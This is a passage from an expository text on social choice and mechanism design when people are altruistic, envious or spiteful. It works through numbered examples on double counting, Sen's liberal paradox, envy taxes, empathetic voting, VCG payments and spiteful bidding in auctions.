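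Bergstrom considers people who are purely altruistic, meaning that they care about others' well-being as those others see it. He shows that if their private values for a project add up to more than its cost, some way of sharing the cost makes everyone better off. A project that fails this private test can still be in everyone's interest, as with the one that cost Ana and Ben a unit each and gave Chloe 1.9. But Ana and Ben could do better by giving Chloe the two units directly, so the project looks good only because they haven't made that transfer. Bergstrom therefore starts from situations in which no transfer alone could benefit everyone. Even then, some projects that fail the private test can benefit everyone. But if the private values of a small increase in a public good add up to less than its cost, then under standard assumptions about preferences and costs, no increase can make everyone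 better off.

The exception is paternalistic concern. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have a lounge but doesn't care what he pays for it, and he feels the same about her study. Each then gains 100 + 50 − 125 = $25 from moving, so $300 is the right figure in this case. According to Bergstrom, Michael Jones-Lee found that when people's concern focuses on others' safety, the right value lies between the private total and the total that includes altruism. The donors who preferred giving smokers nicotine patches to giving them cash were also paternalistic in this sense.

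Michael Hanemann objected that altruism is as legitimate a reason to value something as any other. Bergstrom's argument is compatible with this, since it only requires people who count others' benefits to count others' costs too. Whether a government should act on paternalistic concern is a separate question, and a group that accepts Mori's sovereignty condition would say it should not.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

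All of these totals need a common scale. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) treats people's utilities as comparable when we can express them all in a single unit, and shows that a planner who meets certain conditions on group choice will then maximize their sum. Relative utilitarianism, a popular way to set the scale, puts each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1 before adding. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it in 1999 from axioms about how a group's ranking should respond to its members' preferences. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends it to people who disagree about probabilities by averaging their beliefs.

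Rescaling everyone's utility to the same range can make double counting worse when some people are altruists. Suppose Gandhi's and Bundy's base utilities, G and B, each run from 0 to 1, and every combination is possible. Gandhi's full utility is G + B, which runs from 0 to 2, while Bundy's is just B. Rescaling halves Gandhi's to ½G + ½B, which gives him the same influence as Bundy, but half of that influence goes toward Bundy's base utility. The sum is then ½G + 1½B, so Bundy counts three times as much as Gandhi, compared with twice as much before rescaling.

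Under the same assumption about what is possible, the siblings' effective weights become 0.83 for Primus and 1.04 for each of the others. Primus now counts 20% less than they do, instead of 8% less. But the size of this penalty depends on which options are available. With a single prize to award, the rescaled total is 1 if Primus gets it and 1.05 if one of the others does.

With only two options, rescaling turns the sum into a majority vote, since each person gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. If we rescale base utilities, the workshop wins two to one. If we rescale full utilities, Ben's whole vote moves to the park once his care weight on Ana passes one third.

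When there is a third option, a person's concern for others can count against her even if it doesn't change her ranking. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one person gives three options rescaled utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them ⅓, 1 and 0. The first option wins with a total of 4/3, against 1 for the second. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to ½, that option wins with 3/2 against 4/3, although both people still rank the two options as before.

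A care weight of 0.6 is enough to produce exactly this change. If the first person puts that weight on the second, her utilities become 1.2, 0.6 and 0, which rescale to 1, ½ and 0. She still prefers the first option, and the group would have chosen it if she had been selfish. Rescaling base utilities instead would remove this penalty, but the group would first have to separate what she wants for herself from what she wants for the other person, which it can't do from her choices alone.

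## Envy, rank and votes about other people's lives

A group that can't agree on a common utility scale can still look for Pareto improvements, which don't require one. But envy makes these improvements rarer, and a single envious member can eliminate them all.

Suppose a fourth friend, Dora, joins Ana, Ben and Chloe, and her preferences are the reverse of Ana's. Whatever makes Ana better off makes Dora worse off, so a change can be a Pareto improvement only if Ana is indifferent to it. If Ana is never indifferent between two options, every option is Pareto optimal, including one that Ana, Ben and Chloe all detest. The Pareto principle then rules out no option, and it gives the group no reason to prefer the status quo.

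Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either. If Dora's utility is always minus Ana's, the two cancel in an equally weighted sum, and the group's decision depends only on Ben's and Chloe's utilities. If Ana and Dora have different positive weights, the group favors whichever of them has the larger weight.

When envy is milder, some changes can still benefit both people. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a care weight of −0.5 on the other's base utility. A change that adds 4 to Ana's base utility and 1 to Ben's leaves Ben worse off, because his overall utility changes by 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. When both base utilities rise, both people end up better off only if the smaller increase is more than half the larger one. With weights of −1, no change can benefit both, and with weights below −1, both can benefit only if both base utilities fall.

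### Sen's liberal paradox

The Pareto principle can also conflict with personal freedom. Amartya Sen proved this in 1970, using the example of a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. His last choice is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

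If what a man reads is his own business, the group should rank "nobody reads the book" above "the prude reads it", as the prude does, and "the lewd man reads it" above "nobody reads it", as the lewd man does. But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd man reads it", so the group should rank those two the same way. These three rankings form a cycle, so for each option there is another that the group ranks higher.

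Sen's theorem generalizes this. It requires that a rule work for any preferences people might have, that the group prefer A to B if everyone does, and that at least two people each have at least one pair of options over which the group must follow their preference, whichever way it goes. No rule can meet all three requirements and always leave the group with a best option. Suppose one person decides between x and y and another between z and w, with all four options different. From best to worst, the first person ranks them w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The group must rank x above y because the first person does, and z above w because the second does. It must also rank y above z and w above x because both people do. Every option is then ranked below another, so none is best. The cases in which the two pairs overlap work in much the same way.

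Many replies reject one of the assumptions. Julian Blau pointed out in 1975 that both men in the example are meddlesome, since each cares more about the other's reading than about his own. With two people, the circle disappears if at least one of them is not meddlesome, but this doesn't solve the problem when both are.

Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could waive their rights. If the prude insists on not reading the book, the lewd man will read it, which the prude likes least. The prude would do better to give up his right and read it himself. This restores the unanimous choice, but somebody may have to enforce the agreement. If each man controls only his own reading, and both may read the book, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The prude is better off not reading and the lewd man is better off reading, whatever the other does. Enforcing the agreement would mean checking what each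 of them reads in private.

Sen preferred to limit the Pareto principle. The lewd man might want the prude to read the book but think this wish shouldn't count, because the prude's reading is none of his business. The group would then have no unanimous preference to respect, and the lewd man would read the book. This resembles laundering preferences, except that the person chooses which of his own preferences to withdraw, so it works only if somebody is willing to withdraw one.

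Robert Nozick argued that rights don't belong in a group's ranking. Each man decides what he reads, and the group ranks only the options that remain. This removes the circle, but both men still prefer another outcome to the one they get.

Giving up the Pareto principle isn't always enough to avoid a circular ranking, as another of Gibbard's examples shows. Ana wants her bedroom walls to be the same colour as Ben's, and Ben wants his to be a different colour from hers. If the group must follow each person's wishes about their own walls, it prefers Ana to repaint whenever the colours differ and Ben to repaint whenever they match. This makes the group's ranking circular, even though we haven't assumed that the group respects unanimity.

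Meddling like that in Sen's example depends on caring about what others do rather than how well off they are. Ray and Vohra observe that when people affect one another only through their utilities, a liberal in Sen's sense must also accept the Pareto principle. Suppose reading the book lowers the prude's base utility by one unit and raises the lewd man's by one. Both then have lower base utility if only the prude reads it than if only the lewd man does. In a coherent system, the two men can't both prefer the prude to read it, however much they dislike each other.

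### A status race

Competition for rank can make people work too hard. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose how much income x to earn, and each gets

x − x²/2 − 0.3 × (the other's income)

The term x²/2 is the burden of effort, and the last term is envy. Ana can't change Ben's income, so she raises her own until the added effort offsets the added income, at x = 1. Ben does the same, and each gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If both earned only 0.7, each would get 0.7 − 0.245 − 0.21 = 0.245. But neither will cut back alone, because whoever did would lose income and the benefit would go to the other.

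A tax of 30% solves the problem. Each person now keeps 0.7 of every unit earned, so both stop at x = 0.7. The government collects 0.21 from each and returns it as a payment that doesn't depend on what they earn, so both end up with 0.245. If the government wasted the revenue instead, each would get less than 0.1, and both would be worse off than they were in the race.

The race occurs because Ana envies Ben's income regardless of how hard he works for it. If he cuts his income from 1 to 0.9, he loses only 0.005, because he also saves effort, but she gains 0.03. If each instead envied the other's utility, again with a weight of −0.3, his cut would give her less than 0.002. Both would still choose x = 1 and get about 0.385 each, which the tax would reduce to 0.35. There would be no waste to correct, as the theorem on love and hate implies. We therefore need to know what people envy, as well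 as how much, to justify a tax.

A planner who excludes envy, as Harsanyi wanted, would reject the tax even though both taxpayers support it, because it lowers each person's base utility from 0.5 to 0.455. Robert Frank argues instead that a good measure of welfare should include people's concern with relative position. The case for the tax is stronger if rank brings practical advantages, such as a home near the best school, because the planner can count those advantages without approving of envy.

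The case is weaker if only Ana is envious. The tax still raises her utility by 0.045, but it now lowers Ben's by the same amount, so it only moves utility from the person without envy to the person with it. One possible compromise is to act on envy when everyone agrees, but not to treat people as worse off because they are envious.

### Fairness among people who compare themselves

This compromise needs a way to decide who is worse off without adding up utilities. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Fair social orderings*, rank allocations of private goods using only people's own rankings, with no common scale of utility. They avoid Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result by also considering which bundles of goods each person finds equally good. For instance, we can find the share of the group's resources that each person would consider as good as what they have, and give priority to the person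 whose share is smallest.

Economists have extended this approach to people who care about what others have. In one version, a person's equivalent income is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good for that person as the present situation. Suppose Ana has 10, Ben has 6 and Chloe has 5. Ana and Chloe care only about their own incomes, so their equivalent incomes are 10 and 5. Ben's utility is his income minus half the average of the others' incomes, or 6 − 3.75 = 2.25. If everyone had 4.5, his utility would also be 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, so his equivalent income is 4.5. By this measure he is the worst off, although he is richer than Chloe.

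A planner who gives absolute priority to the lowest equivalent will help Ben before Chloe. If the planner can't transfer money, she will even destroy one unit of Ana's income, because this raises Ben's equivalent to 5. This doesn't violate the Pareto principle, because Ben gains. Surveys suggest that people disagree about such cases. In a questionnaire that Erik Schokkaert reported in 1999, about 60% of respondents thought it fair to give more to one person even if this increased inequality. But in one by James Konow, up to 80% thought it unfair to give two people unequal increases. Neither survey specified whether the people in the story were envious.

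The alternative is to compare people by their own incomes and give priority to whoever has least. This ranking helps Chloe first and never destroys income. In this example it never conflicts with unanimity, even though it uses no information about envy. Everyone can prefer a change only if Ana's and Chloe's incomes rise, and then Ben's must rise too, to make up for his envy. More generally, if nobody is altruistic and a planner can always divide extra resources so that everybody gains, some fair rankings respect unanimity without using information about how people feel about others. A planner who rejects equality of resources as her standard of fairness does need that information.

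Altruism causes more trouble than envy here. *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare* considers people who care about other species, and shows that a planner can't both favour equality among humans and always respect their unanimous preferences. For example, suppose Ana would give up 4 units of income for an improvement in animal welfare, and Ben would give up 1. Without the improvement, moving from incomes of 8 for Ana and 6 for Ben, or (8, 6), to (7, 7) makes them more equal. But both are indifferent between (8, 6) without the improvement and (4, 5) with it, and between (7, 7) without it and (3, 6) with it. A planner who favours the first move and respects their preferences must therefore also favour moving from (4, 5) to (3, 6) with the improvement, which makes them less equal.

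One solution is to respect unanimous preferences only when doing so doesn't reduce the welfare of other species. But combining this restricted form of unanimity with equality gives a form of dictatorship to the people who care most about other species.

### Voting on the Saturday outing

Voting doesn't require comparing people's utilities, but their concern for others still affects the result. For example, Ben votes for the park instead of the workshop because he cares about Ana, and his switch gives the park the majority.

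The classic limits on voting rules still apply when voters care about one another. **Arrow's theorem** concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule ranks one option above another whenever everyone does, and its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, then there must be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences the group always follows. The theorem assumes nothing about why people rank the options as they do, so it applies to altruistic and envious voters too.

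If people place fixed care weights on one another's full utilities, every combination of rankings is still possible, so a rule has to deal with all of them. For any rankings, we can pick full utilities that express them and subtract from each person's full utility the part that comes from caring about others. This leaves base utilities that would produce exactly those rankings. To escape the theorem, we also have to restrict people's base utilities.

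**The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem** shows that, with three or more options and no payments, a rule that involves no chance and chooses an option whenever everyone ranks it first must either have a dictator or sometimes reward lying. This too holds whether or not people's rankings include concern for others. Ma, Meir and Parkes, in *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, extend the result to rules that may charge people but never pay them. With two people and at least three options, any such rule that never rewards lying and respects unanimity is a dictatorship if a person's utility may fall with their payment in any way. VCG avoids dictatorship because it assumes that paying a dollar lowers a person's utility by the same amount whichever option wins.

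Groups can often avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem when people's preferences have a simple structure, but concern for others may destroy that structure. One such structure is that people care only about what they get themselves. For example, if three people are choosing rooms, each can pick in turn from those that are left. Selfish people have no reason to lie about which room they like best, and the result is Pareto optimal. Suppose Ana picks first, Chloe second and Ben third, and their base utilities are these:

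| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana puts a care weight of 0.5 on Ben, she would prefer to take room 2 and leave room 1 for him, which would give her 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. But Chloe picks before Ben and would take room 1, so Ana takes it and gets 3. Chloe then takes room 3, and Ben is left with room 2. Ana and Ben would both be better off if they swapped rooms, and Chloe would be no worse off. Turn-taking therefore no longer guarantees a Pareto optimal result unless people can swap afterwards.

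Another helpful structure is **single-peakedness**, which means that the options can be ordered so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote. If the group always chooses the median favourite, nobody can gain by lying about their own.

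Suppose the friends are choosing a cheap, a moderate or an expensive weekend away. Their base utilities are 3, 1 and 0 for Ben, 0, 1 and 5 for Ana, and 1, 2 and 0 for Chloe. Each person's utilities have a single peak, and the moderate weekend wins. Now let Ben put a care weight of 0.5 on Ana's base utility. His utilities become 3, 1.5 and 2.5, so he likes the moderate weekend least. A majority now prefers cheap to expensive, expensive to moderate, and moderate to cheap, so Ben's concern for Ana has created a cycle with no overall winner. This can't happen if everyone's base utility curve is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly or falls ever faster along the scale, because adding concave curves with positive weights gives another concave curve. Envy subtracts one curve from another, so it can create a second peak even when all the base curves are concave.

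### Empathetic voting

Ben also needs to know how much Ana likes each option before he can vote well. *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014) proposes that voters report only their own tastes and how much they care about each person they know, and that a computer combine these reports. Each voter divides a total weight of 1 among herself and her neighbours in the network. In the local version, she cares about her neighbours' base utilities, and in the global version, she cares about their full utilities.

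The group chooses the option with the highest total utility. In both versions, this amounts to a vote in which some people's tastes count for more than others'. In the local version, a person's voting weight is the sum of the weights that everyone, including that person, puts on them. In the global version, a person's voting weight is their effective weight multiplied by the share they keep for themselves.

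Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, illustrate this with four people and three options, A, B and C. We can call the people Ed, Fay, Gus and Hana:

| | Ranking | Weight on self | Weight on others | Local voting weight | Global voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | A, B, C | 0.4 | Fay 0.2, Gus 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Fay | A, C, B | 0.2 | Ed 0.1, Gus 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
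| Gus | B, A, C | 0.2 | Ed 0.2, Hana 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Hana | C, B, A | 0.8 | Gus 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.36 |

Each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. With equal votes, A wins with 5 points against 4 for B and 3 for C. In the local version, B wins with 5.1 against 3.7 for A and 3.2 for C. The published total for A is 3.3, but the voting weights give 3.7. In the global version, C wins with 5.0 against 4.4 for B and 2.6 for A. Fay cares mostly about Gus and Gus mostly about Hana, so Hana gains much of their influence.

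The voting weights always add up to the number of voters, so caring about someone means giving up part of one's own vote. Fay is left with about a quarter of a vote. This is less unfair than it looks, because with the global weights she prefers C to her own favourite, A, once we include her concern for the others, and so does Gus.

The result depends on the points as well as the care weights. A care weight of 0.5 means that Ben keeps two thirds of his vote and gives one third to Ana. If each person gives one point to their own favourite, the workshop wins by 1.67 to 1.33, although Ben would vote for the park if he filled in the ballot himself. The points don't record that Ana's preference is much stronger than his.

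A computer can find the winner in a large network by guessing everyone's utilities, then repeatedly updating each person's utility from those of their neighbours. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most 1 − m, where m is the smallest weight that anyone puts on themselves. The computer drops an option once the remaining error is too small to change the fact that the option is losing. In one run with 1,000 voters and five options, this took 24 rounds and less than two milliseconds. The method assumes that everyone puts some weight on themselves and that no weight is negative, so it can't handle envy.

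To find out how much ignoring empathy matters, Salehi-Abari and Boutilier simulated networks of 1,000 voters who each kept a quarter of their weight for themselves and divided the rest equally among their neighbours. With five options and random rankings, an ordinary points vote chose a different winner from the local version 58% of the time and from the global version 51% of the time. On average, using the ordinary vote lost the group 28% of the difference in total utility between the best and worst options when compared with the local version, and 22% when compared with the global version. Using one of these two versions in place of the other lost only about 1%.

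They also used 3,800 complete ballots from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish election. Ignoring empathy changed the winner in 23–46% of runs, depending on the version and the points system. But when only first choices scored points, the average loss was less than 3%, perhaps because some candidates were broadly popular.

I would treat these figures as a demonstration that empathy can matter, because the care weights are invented. Voters who keep only a quarter of their weight for themselves are very generous. When they kept three quarters, an ordinary vote differed from the global version in only about 30% of runs. The shape of the network also matters, because many voters have only one neighbour, to whom they give three quarters of their vote. In the local version, someone with 40 such neighbours casts about 30 votes, so a few popular people can decide the result. The simulation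 also places the Dublin ballots in the network at random. Real friends often vote alike, which would make it less important whose vote counts for more. If the Irish voters already had their neighbours in mind when they voted, the method counts that concern twice.

*Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) applies the same framework to experts who must agree on a response to an emergency. The weight an expert puts on a colleague might reflect trust in her judgement more than care for her happiness, and it is hard to distinguish the two using only a reported number.

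Voters can also lie about their care weights. In the four-person example, C wins in the global version but gives Ed his lowest full utility. If he claims to care about nobody, his voting weight rises from 0.71 to 1.53 and Hana's falls from 2.36 to 1.84. B then wins with 4.2 points against 3.9 each for A and C. Ed is better off with B than C, even counting his concern for the others, and he faces no penalty for lying.

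## Why payment rules stop rewarding honesty

Ed could lie about his care weights because the lie cost him nothing. VCG charges people for their reports' influence, which keeps them honest if each cares only about their own net payoff (base utility minus payment). But if Ben also cares about Ana's net payoff, he may gain by lying, because his report affects what she pays.

### Sparing a friend a payment

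Suppose the friends report their base utilities honestly, so the workshop wins by 9 to 8. If Ben were absent, Ana and Chloe would choose the park, which is worth 6 to them together. The workshop is worth 5 to them, so Ben pays the difference of 1. If Chloe were absent, Ana and Ben would choose the park, which is worth 8 to them together, while the workshop is worth 4, so Chloe pays 4. Ana pays nothing because Ben and Chloe would choose the workshop without her.

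Now let Ben put a care weight of 0.5 on Ana's net payoff. If he is honest, his full utility is 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Suppose he claims instead that the park is worth 6 to him and the workshop nothing. The park wins by 12 to 5, and nobody pays:

| | Payment if Ben is honest | Net payoff | Payment if Ben lies | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

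Ben's full utility is now 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. The lie reduces his own net payoff by one unit but gives Ana six.

Ben would do no better by reporting his full utility than by reporting his base utilities, even though his full utility is what he really wants. As before, the park would win by 11 to 9, but Ana would have to pay 4, because without her the workshop would have won by 9 to 5. Her net payoff would be 2, so Ben's full utility would again be 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. He gets 5 only by exaggerating, because the park then wins even without Ana, so she pays nothing.

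To find the step that fails, we can write out Ben's net payoff under VCG:

(his value for the chosen option) + (the others' reported total for it) − (the best total the others could have had without him)

Ben's report can't change the last term of his net payoff. The first two terms add up to the total that VCG maximizes when he is honest, so if he is selfish, he can't gain by misreporting. Ana's net payoff has the same form, but its last term is the best total that Ben and Chloe could have had without her, which does depend on Ben's report. The proof that VCG works leaves out this effect because it assumes that nobody cares what others pay.

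Even a tiny care weight can make people lie. Suppose Ben is indifferent to Ana but slightly fond of Chloe. If he claims that the park is worth 0 to him and the workshop 6, Chloe's payment falls from 4 to 0. If he instead slightly dislikes her, he can claim 2 for the park and 3.5 for the workshop, which raises her payment to 4.5. In both cases the group still goes to the workshop and Ben still pays 1, so he can help or hurt Chloe for free.

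Two friends can also override someone else by lying. Suppose the workshop is worth 20 to Chloe, and Ana and Ben care about each other a little. If both claim that the park is worth 30 and the workshop nothing, the park wins 60 to 20. Neither pays, because the park would still win 30 to 20 if either stayed out. If Ana became honest, the park would still win but Ben would pay 14, so she keeps lying to protect him, and he does the same for her. Their lies produce a total base utility of 8 instead of 24. Selfish people could tell the same lies, but each would do just as well by being honest.

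### Bidding against a rival

When only one item is for sale, VCG becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Selfish bidders should bid what the item is worth to them. Spiteful bidders have a reason to bid more, because a losing bid can set the price a rival pays.

*Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example with two bidders who value an item at 5 and 10. Each puts a care weight of −0.1 on the other's surplus, which is value minus price. If both bid honestly, the bidder with the higher value pays the loser's bid of 5 and has a surplus of 5, which lowers the loser's full utility by 0.5. If the loser bids 8 instead, the winner's surplus falls to 2, and the reduction in the loser's full utility is only 0.2.

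Bidding 8 is safe if she knows that her rival will bid 10. If she doesn't know, she may win and pay more than the item is worth to her. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) worked out how far above her own value she should bid. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each puts a weight of −α on the other's surplus. Let b(v) be the equilibrium bid of someone with value v, and b′(v) the rate at which this bid rises with v.

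Now suppose a bidder with value v raises her bid slightly, to that of someone whose value is higher by a small amount ε. This has two effects:

- With probability ε, she now beats a rival whose value is about the same as hers. She pays about b(v) for something worth v, so she loses b(v) − v. She also misses the pleasure of seeing her rival make that loss, which was worth α(b(v) − v) to her.
- With probability of about 1 − v, her rival has a higher value and still wins, but pays ε × b′(v) more. This is worth α times as much to her.

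In equilibrium the cost and the benefit must be equal:

(1 + α)(b(v) − v) = α(1 − v) b′(v)

A bidder with a value of 1 has no reason to overbid, because no rival has a higher value, so b(1) = 1. The solution is the straight line

b(v) = (α + (1 + α)v) / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.25, a bidder whose value is 0.4 bids 0.5. Overbidding falls from about 0.17 at a value of 0 to nothing at a value of 1, because bidders with low values are more likely to lose and so to set the price. Morgan and colleagues show that the same formula holds for any number of bidders, and argue that spite could explain why people overbid in laboratory auctions.

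Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, measure spite on a different scale, with bidders who maximize a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. Vetsikas and Jennings (2007), in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, use weights of this kind, 1 − s on a bidder's own profit and s on her rivals' losses, and find a bid of (v + s)/(1 + s). This matches the formula in α if s = α/(1 + α). For example, an α of 0.25 is an s of 0.2, and both formulas then give a bid of 0.5 for a value of 0.4. Using 0.25 for s by mistake would give 0.52.

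Overbidding raises the seller's revenue. When α is 0.25, the average price in this second-price auction is 0.44, compared with 0.33 when both bidders are selfish. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the average price is 0.37 with the same amount of spite. Brandt and colleagues find that second-price auctions bring in more than first-price ones unless bidders are completely selfish or care only about hurting their rivals.

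If everyone is equally spiteful, the person who values the item most still wins. Sharma and Sandholm show that this person can lose when some people are more spiteful than others. Suppose one bidder has an α of 0.5 and the other is selfish and so bids honestly. The spiteful bidder's best bid is (v + 0.5)/1.5, where v is her value for the item. If v is 0.4, she bids 0.6 and beats a rival whose value is 0.5, although she pays 0.1 more than the item is worth to her.

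Spite can also make people bid less than their true value. Suppose an item is worth 8 to a bidder with an α of 0.5, and a rival who values it at only 4 bids 7. She would gain 1 by winning, but if she bids just under 7, the rival overpays by almost 3, which is worth almost 1.5 to her. Her best bid therefore depends on the other bids, so she has no dominant strategy. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model*, study this problem when bidders know one another's values and each bidder is equally spiteful towards all the others. With three or more bidders, underbidding can reduce the revenue that a seller can count on to as little as half the second-highest value.

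An organizer can exploit a bidder's spite by threatening to help her rival. If he knows that she puts a weight of −0.1 or lower on the rival's money, he can announce that the rival will receive $1,100 unless she pays $100. She would lose no money by refusing, but she would dislike the rival's gain at least as much as losing $110 herself, so she pays. This example simplifies a mechanism by Chen and Micali that can raise any amount of money this way without selling the item.

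Businesses can have commercial reasons for spite, since a competitor that overpays for a licence has less money to compete with later. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum, in which Cellcom paid 30% more than Pelephone for a worse bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom went to court, claiming that the auction's design allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. The difference in price doesn't prove spite, because companies also raise their bids when they want more spectrum.

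Aradhye and colleagues ask which ways of selling a single item keep bidders honest under even the weakest form of spite, where bidders put their own payoff first and hurt others only when doing so doesn't reduce it. They require that the mechanism never pay bidders and that honest bidders never end up worse off than if they had stayed away. They prove that only one kind of mechanism meeting these requirements makes honesty ex post optimal. The seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order, offers each a price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid, and sells to the first who accepts. Under any other rule, some loser could affect what the winner gets or pays.

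These mechanisms can easily sell the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most. If the price is 0.5, a bidder who values the item at 0.6 may buy it before the seller reaches someone who values it at 0.9. If we also require the winner to have the highest bid, or the mechanism to treat all bidders alike, the only mechanism left is one that never sells the item.

This result is severe partly because ex post optimality is a strict standard. It requires honesty to be best even for a loser who knows exactly how far she can raise her bid without winning. In a real sealed-bid auction, a bidder who is spiteful only when it doesn't lower her own payoff would hesitate to overbid, because she might win.

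### When a value depends on what someone else knows

Suppose Ben cares whether Ana enjoys her Saturday but not what she pays. If he knows how much she likes each option, VCG works again, because he can report 5 for the park and 4 for the workshop and has no reason to exaggerate. If he doesn't know, he can't work out his own value for the park until he learns hers, so he is like a bidder with interdependent values.

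For example, suppose two companies are bidding for the right to drill in an oil field. Each has a private signal from its own survey, s₁ or s₂, and the field is worth

v₁ = s₁ + s₂/2

v₂ = s₂ + s₁/2

Company 1's signal is 10 and Company 2's is 6, so the field is worth 13 to Company 1 and 11 to Company 2. Company 1 should win, but charging it 11, the second-highest value, would give it a reason to lie. If it reported a signal of 7, the mechanism would calculate values of 10 and 9.5. Company 1 would still win but pay only 9.5.

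The solution is to charge the winner what the field would be worth to it if its signal were just high enough to win. With a signal of 6, Company 1 would tie with Company 2, and the field would be worth 6 + 3 = 9 to both. Company 1 therefore pays 9 and gains 4. Its report no longer affects the price, so it can't gain by lying. To win, Company 2 would have to report a signal above 10, and it would pay 10 + 5 = 15 for a field worth 11 to it.

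Honesty is therefore ex post optimal here, but not a dominant strategy. If Company 2 falsely reported a signal of 9.5, an honest Company 1 would win and pay 14.25 for a field worth 13.

This payment rule relies on **single crossing**, which means that a person's signal affects their own value more than other people's. In the example, one more unit of s₁ adds 1 to v₁ and only ½ to v₂. Suppose instead that Company 2 has equipment especially useful in rich fields, and the values are v₁ = s₁ + 3 and v₂ = 2s₁. If Company 1's signal is 1, the field is worth 4 to it and 2 to Company 2, so Company 1 should win. If its signal is 5, the values are 8 and 10, so it should lose.

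No payments can make Company 1 honest about both signals in this case. Let p be the extra amount it pays if it reports 1 and wins rather than reporting 5 and losing. It will report a signal of 1 honestly only if p is at most 4, and a signal of 5 honestly only if p is at least 8. No p meets both conditions, because winning is worth more to Company 1 when its signal is 5, which is when it should lose.

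A similar problem arises if a signal has several dimensions. Suppose Company 1 knows both how much oil there is, c, and how much it would save by using its own pipeline, t. The field is worth t + c to Company 1 and 4 + c to Company 2, so Company 1 should win whenever t is above 4. If t is 5 and c is 2, Company 1 should win a field worth 7 to it. If t is 2 and c is 6, it should lose a field worth 8 to it. For honesty to be Company 1's best choice in both cases, the extra payment for winning would have to be at most 7 and at least 8, which is impossible. The conflict arises because the amount Company 1 is willing to pay depends only on the sum of t and c, while the right decision depends on t alone.

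Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu proved in 2001 that this difficulty is typical. When values are interdependent and signals have several dimensions, it is usually impossible to both choose the best option and keep people honest, even if honesty only has to be best on average. *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) cites a stronger result by Jehiel, Moldovanu and co-authors about ex post honesty. In general, the only rules that ensure it for everyone without using chance are those that choose the same option whatever people report.

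### Settling for part of the total

A group that can't guarantee the best total may still be able to guarantee a fraction of it. Cohen and colleagues study this for public projects, such as a bridge or a library, when each person has a one-dimensional signal.

Single crossing can be extended to choices among projects by requiring that, when a person's signal rises, the projects whose total value rises fastest are also those whose value to that person rises fastest. Under this condition, and for a broad class of values, payments can make honesty ex post optimal while the group chooses the best project.

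Without such a condition, no deterministic mechanism that rewards honesty can guarantee any fixed share of the best total. Choosing one of m projects at random gives at least 1/m of the best total on average, and no randomized mechanism that rewards honesty can guarantee more.

For auctions, a milder condition helps. A rise in one person's signal must add less to their value when other people's signals are already high. If each value is also the sum of a part that depends on the person's own signal and a part that depends on the others', a mechanism that makes honesty best can guarantee a quarter of the best total. But for public projects, Cohen and colleagues show that even under these conditions, no mechanism can guarantee more than 1/m of the best total if honesty must remain best once everyone knows how the random choices turned out.

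A mechanism can restore the guarantee of a quarter if it can exclude people from a project, as with a swimming pool that admits only members. It randomly excludes some people and uses their signals to help estimate what the projects are worth to everyone else. The excluded people get nothing whatever they report, so they have no reason to lie. With four projects, choosing at random already guarantees a quarter, so the mechanism improves on random choice only when there are more than four. It also assumes that people are selfish. If the mechanism excluded Ana but she cared about Ben, she might lie to get him the project he wants.

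### When care weights are private

Ben's report can affect what Ana pays, and he privately knows both how much he likes each option and how much he cares about her. The designer of a payment rule must therefore deal with people who care about each other's payments and whose private information has more than one dimension.

The results for interdependent values don't settle this case, because people in those models care about one another's information but not about one another's payments. Suppose Ana and Ben each value an item at between 0 and 1. Ana is selfish, while Ben puts a weight w, between 0.1 and 0.2, on Ana. To maximize the sum of full utilities, the group should give Ben the item only if his value is more than (1 + w) times hers.

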